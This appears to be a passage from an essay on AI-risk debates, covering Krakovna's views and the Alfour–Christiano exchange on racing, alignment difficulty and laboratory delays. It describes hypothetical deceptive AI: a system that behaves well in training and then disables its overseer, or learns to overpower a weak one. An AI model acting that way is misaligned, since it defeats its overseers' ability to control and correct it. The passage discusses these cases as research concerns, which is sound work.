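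The poll establishes only that people who worked on alignment every day could accept many of Yudkowsky's technical premises and still reject his conclusion that an AI had to stop everyone else. Several rejected it because they thought people could do this themselves. The team's list of implications for its own work included both more technical research and more work on cooperation, such as controls on computing power and norms about what to publish.

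About a year later, Krakovna returned to the questions. She was somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation, because governance had made a lot of progress and many people had come to accept the risks. Much the same events had encouraged MIRI. But she also thought that AI systems' ability to deceive was lagging a bit behind their usefulness for alignment research, roughly as Christiano had hoped. Like the institute in the third row of the model, she had become more hopeful about coordination without losing hope about alignment, and her comment did not call for a halt. This is only one person's view, though, and she worked for a company that a halt would have stopped.

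### A pessimist who began with the race

Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a small AI safety company, debated Christiano on 11 December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, in a written chat that Conjecture later published. Alfour gave three reasons for his pessimism, and the first was a race to the bottom. The others were that alignment was hard in ways that people are bad at dealing with, and that the pace of the race left little time to get better at this.

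Christiano asked what the race would do. He expected laboratories to spend between 5% and 50% of their investment on alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. If the danger was significant but subtle, he expected concern to delay AI by three to six months, and in his typical bad scenario by one to two years. Alfour agreed about the delay, and thought a big part of the reason was that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were both worried and in the lead. He expected less spending, about 1% to 5%, but said the bigger problem was that it would be hard to direct the money to alignment work that made any real difference.

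Alfour's worry was mostly technical. He thought the central ideas in alignment were too abstract for researchers to break into smaller parts, and that researchers had too little feedback to tell whether they were making progress. Christiano replied that laboratories could study the main failures safely in advance, for instance by giving an AI a weak overseer and watching whether the AI learned to overpower it.

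They spent most of the conversation on questions like this. Christiano described training a second AI on the same data as the first to judge whether the first one's plans were good. Alfour objected that an AI with access to tools and the internet could become part of a larger system whose aims appear nowhere inside the AI, so inspecting it would not reveal them. Christiano agreed that his methods would do little about that, but he thought that by the time the problem became severe, AI systems would be much better than people at handling it.

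Alfour's argument started from the race but, under questioning, turned out to depend heavily on the difficulty of alignment. This is only one conversation, and Christiano steered it towards the subject he knew best by choosing many of the questions. Conjecture as a whole also expressed both concerns. The company has written that there are no known techniques for making superintelligent systems safe. In October 2023 it also published a proposal for a multinational AGI consortium, which fits Alfour's emphasis on the race, since member countries would have less reason to race one another.

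Near the end, Christiano and Alfour discussed what might persuade laboratories to slow down. Christiano thought a good demonstration, combined with signs that real systems were becoming capable of a takeover, would be enough for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In a laboratory experiment, for example, an AI might behave well throughout its training and then, once it was clever enough, disable its overseer without any earlier failed attempt. Alfour expected people to object that this had only happened in an experiment. Christiano admitted that it would be hard to get a delay of more than a year or two for institutional and political reasons.

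The attacks by AI models in 2026 were more alarming than any experiment. But the delays laboratories have since announced are still well short of the three to six months Christiano had expected for a subtle danger, though further delays may follow.

### The same delay, put to different uses

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about many things, but they gave similar estimates of how much time voluntary restraint could gain. Christiano forecast a year or two, and Yudkowsky had allowed a couple of years in 2021.

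Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed sharply about how much two more years would help. Christiano expected AI systems to be speeding up alignment research by then, so two more years might achieve a lot. Yudkowsky thought the work needed thirty years or more, so two would make little difference. Christiano's view gives people reason to keep doing research and to press laboratories for a delay, while Yudkowsky's leaves government action as the only option.

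The best evidence that technical pessimism did more to set MIRI apart is that far fewer people despaired of alignment than doubted the laboratories would restrain themselves. Hardly anyone in these debates, Christiano included, expected the laboratories to wait for decades, and that doubt was common both to people who called for a shutdown and to people who didn't. But this evidence concerns only what divided the specialists. If laboratories could have been trusted to wait thirty years, Yudkowsky would not have needed to ask governments for anything, however hard he thought alignment was.

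Christiano's later change of mind can't separate the two causes any better than MIRI's case can, although it is closer to a controlled comparison because it involves one person rather than two. He had expected AI to help with alignment in time, but by November 2026 he was calling for a pause because he thought time had nearly run out. By then, the heads of several laboratories had also said that the industry should slow down, so a pause looked more achievable than it had in 2022.
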